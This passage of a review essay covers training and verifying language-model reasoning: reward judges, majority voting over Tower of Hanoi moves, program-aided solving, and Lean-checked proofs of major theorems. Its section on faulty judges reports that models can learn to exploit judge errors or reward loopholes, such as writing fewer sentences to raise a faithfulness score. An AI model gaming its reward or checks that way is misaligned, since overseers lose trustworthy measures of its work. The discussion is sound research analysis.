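Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, suggest a more general limit. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only the answer. They divided problem-solving into planning the steps, executing them and verifying the result, and measured the first two. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each solution contained the essential steps of the reference solution and, if so, whether the Qwen model had carried them out correctly.

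Even the smallest model planned most solutions correctly, and training mainly improved execution. In the 1.5B model, basic logical errors and mistakes about elementary mathematics became much rarer, but false claims about high-school mathematics did not. Training also made the models less sensitive to how randomly tokens were sampled. Before training, trivial wording choices could decide the result. In one problem, the 1.5B model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block".

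The gains came on problems the 1.5B model could already solve some of the time. The largest gain on test problems was about 35 percentage points, for problems the model had solved in about 60% of attempts before training. After training, it solved no test problem that it had never solved before, and the number it solved at least once in 64 attempts did not significantly increase. Qin and colleagues call this a coverage wall.

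The wall is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Raising its success rate from 1% to 60% might not count as solving anything new, but it would greatly help a user who asks once. The models' plans were also mostly sound already, so they had little room to improve.

Qin and colleagues found evidence against a fixed limit in an artificial task, where a small model had to infer a series of actions from a coded question and apply them. Reinforcement learning let the model solve clearly more problems when they removed misleading cues, reduced the number of possible actions or used four times as much training data. They warn that repeated guessing works better in such a small setting than in real mathematics. They also can't rule out that larger models with more training would learn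 new approaches, so the result is a poor guide to the limits of today's best models.

### When the judge is wrong

A step reward is only as reliable as the judge that assigns it, and training rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit than rewards for the final answer.

Judges make many mistakes on hard cases. Pham and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful steps that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 81.5 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8. Adding a list of typical errors to the prompt helped considerably, raising Gemma 4 31B from 68.8 to 77.5. A specially trained Qwen3-4B reached 68.6, and a judge of this kind supplied the step reward in their training experiment, so an imperfect judge can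 still be useful. But Qwen3.5-27B, which scored that experiment's results, had helped to label the judge's training data, so the two may make the same mistakes.

CRAFT has a similar problem, because the same judge model gave the rewards and measured the final faithfulness. To address this, Liu and colleagues had people check 500 of the trained model's solutions to MuSiQue questions. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 93% of the time, averaged over the four checks. It was worse at catching faults, passing 25 of the 108 solutions in which people found claims that the cited documents didn't support.

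If the model had learned to fool the judge, the judge should have approved many more solutions than people did. In the human check, the judge approved 80.0% and people approved 78.4%. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale gaming, though only for one set of questions. Liu and colleagues say that the check reduces the concern about circularity but does not remove it.

Some rewards fail without any obvious exploit. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to improve faithfulness to the process by rewarding a model when its actions depended on its written reasoning, and found no measurable improvement. One suggested explanation is that the model could earn the reward by depending on whether a block of reasoning was present, whatever the block contained. The sufficiency reward in ReFact may have a similar loophole, since GPT-4o could sometimes answer a trivia question from memory when the quotations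 don't settle it.

A model can also raise its share of supported sentences by writing fewer sentences. Gui and colleagues compared FaithRL and GRPO training on GSM8K school math problems, counting a sentence as supported if it matched the reference solution. The share was 74.1% with FaithRL and 67.5% with GRPO. The FaithRL model wrote fewer supported sentences (3,584 against 3,867), but its share was higher because it wrote far fewer unsupported ones (1,254 against 1,861). Its shorter solutions apparently did no harm, since it also solved more of the problems (86.9% against 72.3%). The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so FaithRL may have improved the model's mathematics or only damaged it less than GRPO did.

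Gui and colleagues defend their verifier by arguing that matching a sentence against a short list of evidence is easier than judging whether an argument is valid. This is reasonable, but it means the verifier can pass a sentence that uses the right facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them. The method also needs questions for which someone has already written down the evidence, which Gui and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise gave GPT-4o a reference solution, and they warn that any systematic mistakes by GPT-4o would have corrupted both the rewards and the feedback without showing up in the accuracy figures.

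## Checking steps with votes, programs and proof assistants

Training relies on a judge that can be wrong. Another approach is to let the model write freely and accept a step only if it passes a stricter check. The check can be agreement between repeated attempts, the output of a program, or a proof that a computer can verify. With voting, a small model made a million easy moves without an error, and in 2026 proof assistants confirmed AI-written proofs that link tens of thousands of theorems. Someone still has to make sure the problem given to the checker is the intended one.

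### A million moves by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that isn't trained to think before answering. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move.
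2. It writes the next move and the positions that result.
3. The software discards the reply if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. The software collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning positions go into the prompt for the next move.

The lead of three matters because a wrong move has to beat the right one by the same margin. Suppose there are only two candidate moves, the model picks the right one with probability p, and its replies are independent. The votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). If every vote were reversed, the wrong move would win, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first sequence is p³/(1 − p)³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For a lead of k votes, therefore,

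chance that the right move wins = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right move are 99 to 1 for a single reply and 99³, or about 970,000, to 1 with a lead of three. That is roughly one error per million moves, which is still too many for this puzzle. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

| Lead required | 99% accuracy per reply | 99.9% accuracy per reply |
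|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single reply) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. At that error rate, voting takes only slightly more than three valid replies per move on average. The horizon formula implies that cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long. With voting at 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes the feasible task about 99 times as long.

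### What voting needs

The steps have to be tiny. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the cost would rise accordingly. With short steps, the model also received only the current positions and the previous move, rather than the full history of the solution. Its error rate per move stayed about the same as the tower grew, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out whole solutions, made its first errors surprisingly early in larger puzzles.

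Meyerson and colleagues also included a strategy in every prompt, although it was the one models most often suggested when given none. They describe their experiment as a test of execution, not insight. Using a vote to choose a theorem for a proof is harder, because there may be several good choices and a common choice may be bad.

Finally, the model must not tend to repeat the same error across votes. If it makes the same wrong move 60% of the time in some position, voting until one move leads by three lowers the chance of the right move from 40% to 23%. Such positions seem to have been rare in this puzzle. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. But one move in the full solution took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

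Discarding suspicious replies helped with this problem. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. When the software repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, more moves got wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Formatting errors were apparently a sign that the model was confused, and constrained decoding would have removed that sign by forcing replies into the right format.

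Voting selects the most common answer without checking it against any facts. If a model usually uses the mass in place of the normal force in the sliding-block problem, most of its solutions will give 4.8 m/s², and the vote will select that wrong answer.

### Letting a program compute the answer

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi without any voting, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. In program-aided reasoning, the model writes such code and a computer runs it. For the block, the model might write this in Python:

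```python
mass, pull, mu, g = 2, 10, 0.2, 10
friction = mu * mass * g
acceleration = (pull - friction) / mass
```

The computer returns 3. The model handles retrieval and application, and the program does the computation. Gao and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as program-aided language models (PAL). In 2023, Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM did something similar for logic puzzles. The model translates the puzzle into formulas, and a solver works out what follows. If the solver can't read the formulas, its error message goes back to the model for another try. Faithful CoT, which Lyu and colleagues published the same year, combines ordinary language with code and also uses a solver to produce the final answer.

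Using a program to compute the answer removes one of the doubts about written reasoning, because the answer comes from the program. If someone corrects a line of the code, the answer changes. The program still doesn't show why the model chose those lines.

Some translation mistakes stop the program, while others produce a wrong answer with no error. If the model writes `fricton` in the last line, Python stops with an error that names the undefined word, which usually makes the mistake easy to fix. If it writes `friction = mu * mass`, Python returns the wrong value, 4.8, with no error. In logic, the sentence "no dumpus is hot" should become "for every x, if x is a dumpus, then x is not hot". If the model drops the "not", the solver's derivation is valid but reaches the opposite of the right answer. Dropped negations also caused most of the few wrong derivations by models using LogicGuide.

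The results in marked solutions fit this division of labour. In *PHYRD*, software tools and more time greatly reduced calculation errors but not conceptual ones. Tools don't help with errors outside their scope, and a calculator failed to help GPT-4 on JEEBench for this reason. A model that already calculates well may also gain little from tools.

### How Lean checks a step

A proof assistant checks an argument rather than returning an answer as a program does. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, the user writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already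 checked.

One of GPT-4's errors on JEEBench was to expand (2 − 4y²)² as 4 − 8y². In Lean, the correct expansion looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (y : ℝ) : (2 - 4*y^2)^2 = 4 - 16*y^2 + 16*y^4 := by
  ring
```

The first line of the example says that y is a real number and states the equation. The word `ring` calls a procedure that proves equations by rearranging both sides into a standard form, and Lean accepts the proof. GPT-4's version fails:

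```lean
example (y : ℝ) : (2 - 4*y^2)^2 = 4 - 8*y^2 := by
  ring
```

Lean reports an unproved goal, which in ordinary notation is 4 − 16y² + 16y⁴ = 4 − 8y². The left side is now the correct expansion, so the message gives a model the expression it should have written. GPT-4 had no such feedback when it tried to correct its JEEBench solutions, and it mostly failed.

A proof assistant may reject a proof of a true statement because the proof skips a step or calls the wrong procedure. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the model should repair the proof or give up on the statement.

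A model writing proofs in Lean is the closest existing thing to the system that Arora and colleagues imagined. The permitted facts are the axioms, the library and whatever the model has already proved, and the rules are those of logic. But Lean checks each step after the model has written it, so the model can explore, make mistakes and start again. This method also works when correct answers are much rarer than voting requires. A model that writes a correct proof in one attempt out of ten will need about ten attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. A vote among those attempts could easily choose a wrong one.

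### Three long proofs

The strongest evidence that models can complete very long arguments comes from three Lean proofs released in the autumn of 2026:

| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Time taken | Earlier proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Wiles, 1995 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | About 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians |
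| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Months | None |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running an internal Claude model wrote the proof in Lean, following a known simplification of Wiles's argument. People occasionally set priorities but supplied no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

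The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked, it would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting them all right. With a checker to catch each mistake, the model could try that theorem again.

Early attempts failed even with Lean because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the statements and showed which ones still needed proofs. Like MAKER, the platform stored the task's state outside the model.

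Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, mostly chosen by Claude itself. The excerpts contain the same kinds of error as the marked exam solutions. In one, an agent needed a class number, which counts the structures of a particular type, and recalled it as 1. If that were right, a known formula would have to give 1 divided by a whole number, but it gave 5/12. The agent then remembered a related fact and settled on 2, which another agent had already proposed.

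Another excerpt shows an application error. An agent reviewing a lemma cancelled multiplication by r from both sides of an equation, as one can with ordinary numbers. But in that setting, two different things can become equal when multiplied by r, just as 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 give the same hour on a 12-hour clock. The agent had caught itself making a similar mistake less than three hours earlier, but this time another agent had to point it out.

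Agents usually reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one false lemma passed a review, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If nobody had noticed the error, the lemma would have wasted time, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

The platform checked each theorem on the assumption that the theorems it relied on were true, so two theorems could pass while each depended on the other. A separate check therefore recompiled everything and confirmed that no dependencies were circular. In Creswell and Shanahan's terms, the agents had to show that each inference was valid and that the whole trace was connected.

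Kevin Buzzard, who leads an Imperial College London project to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself and confirmed the result (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). He writes that mathematicians learn almost nothing new from the proof about the theorem, which they already believed, but a lot about what AI can now formalize. A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The work took 30 hours, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026).

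### Errors in the published record

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof is spread over more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that this exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy.

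The most serious error was in the published proof of a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes an alternative route that avoids the error.

These errors matter for the 2023 question because the published literature is a natural choice for a set of trusted facts. A model that faithfully followed the flawed argument would have repeated its mistake. A system that accepts only what Lean has checked can't rely on a published theorem until someone has formalized its proof. Formalizing a proof takes much more work, but it exposes such gaps.

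Models that write proofs without Lean still make elementary mistakes in advanced work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Arora and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-4 on less advanced problems, where a mostly competent argument contained a mistake in a trivial step.

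### The Riemann hypothesis

The two proofs above follow arguments by human mathematicians, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as Lean code, without a readable paper. Earlier written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

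A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem proved in the code is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
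- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The last point matters because Lean can contain bugs, including one discovered earlier in the year that affected the soundness of its kernel. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, someone could have added a difficult step as an axiom instead of proving it.

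The check shows that the hypothesis is true, but not why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of several AI models. It reduces the main inequality to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove, although the Lean code proves the full theorem. A version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, so most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary.

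### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

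Someone would discover that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If the author accidentally required a to be a natural number below zero, Lean would accept a one-line proof of the theorem because no such number exists.

The Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of it the year before, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

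The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this way. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups, most of which aren't yet in Mathlib. As of mid-November, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. If a definition left out a simple group, the theorem's list would be incomplete and the theorem unprovable. But an extra entry might go unnoticed if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list.

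A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily be misled.

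Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that each formal statement matches the original. It calls this match "faithfulness", another sense of the word. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalization but fear that a rushed effort could do lasting damage.

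The task is more manageable for an individual researcher. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to check his own papers. An author is well placed to notice when a formal statement differs from the intended one.

### Rules, policies and ordinary facts

Most claims outside mathematics have no comparable checker. Lean can prove that the block accelerates at 3 m/s² if the friction law holds and the coefficient is 0.2, but it can't establish that a real block's coefficient is 0.2. It also can't check how a court decided a case, or whether blood flow in a leg vein is triphasic, unless someone first supplies the facts in formal language. An error in those facts would pass into every conclusion drawn from them.

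Written rules are a more promising subject, because their authors can decide exactly what they mean. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website, which promotes the tool. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove that it has certain security properties, and then test whether the software in use behaves like the model. These tests can miss differences that they don't trigger. The example also concerns software that applies rules, not language models that interpret them.

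Academic evidence on language models and rules is more modest. In the LogicGuide experiments, formal deduction helped two older models work out which actions a set of instructions permits, but the researchers wrote those instructions for the test. Real policies contain words such as "reasonable" and "urgent", and someone has to decide what they cover before a program can apply them. If a hospital's rule lets staff open a patient's record in an emergency, a checker can confirm that access was allowed if the case counts as an emergency, but a doctor has to judge whether it does.
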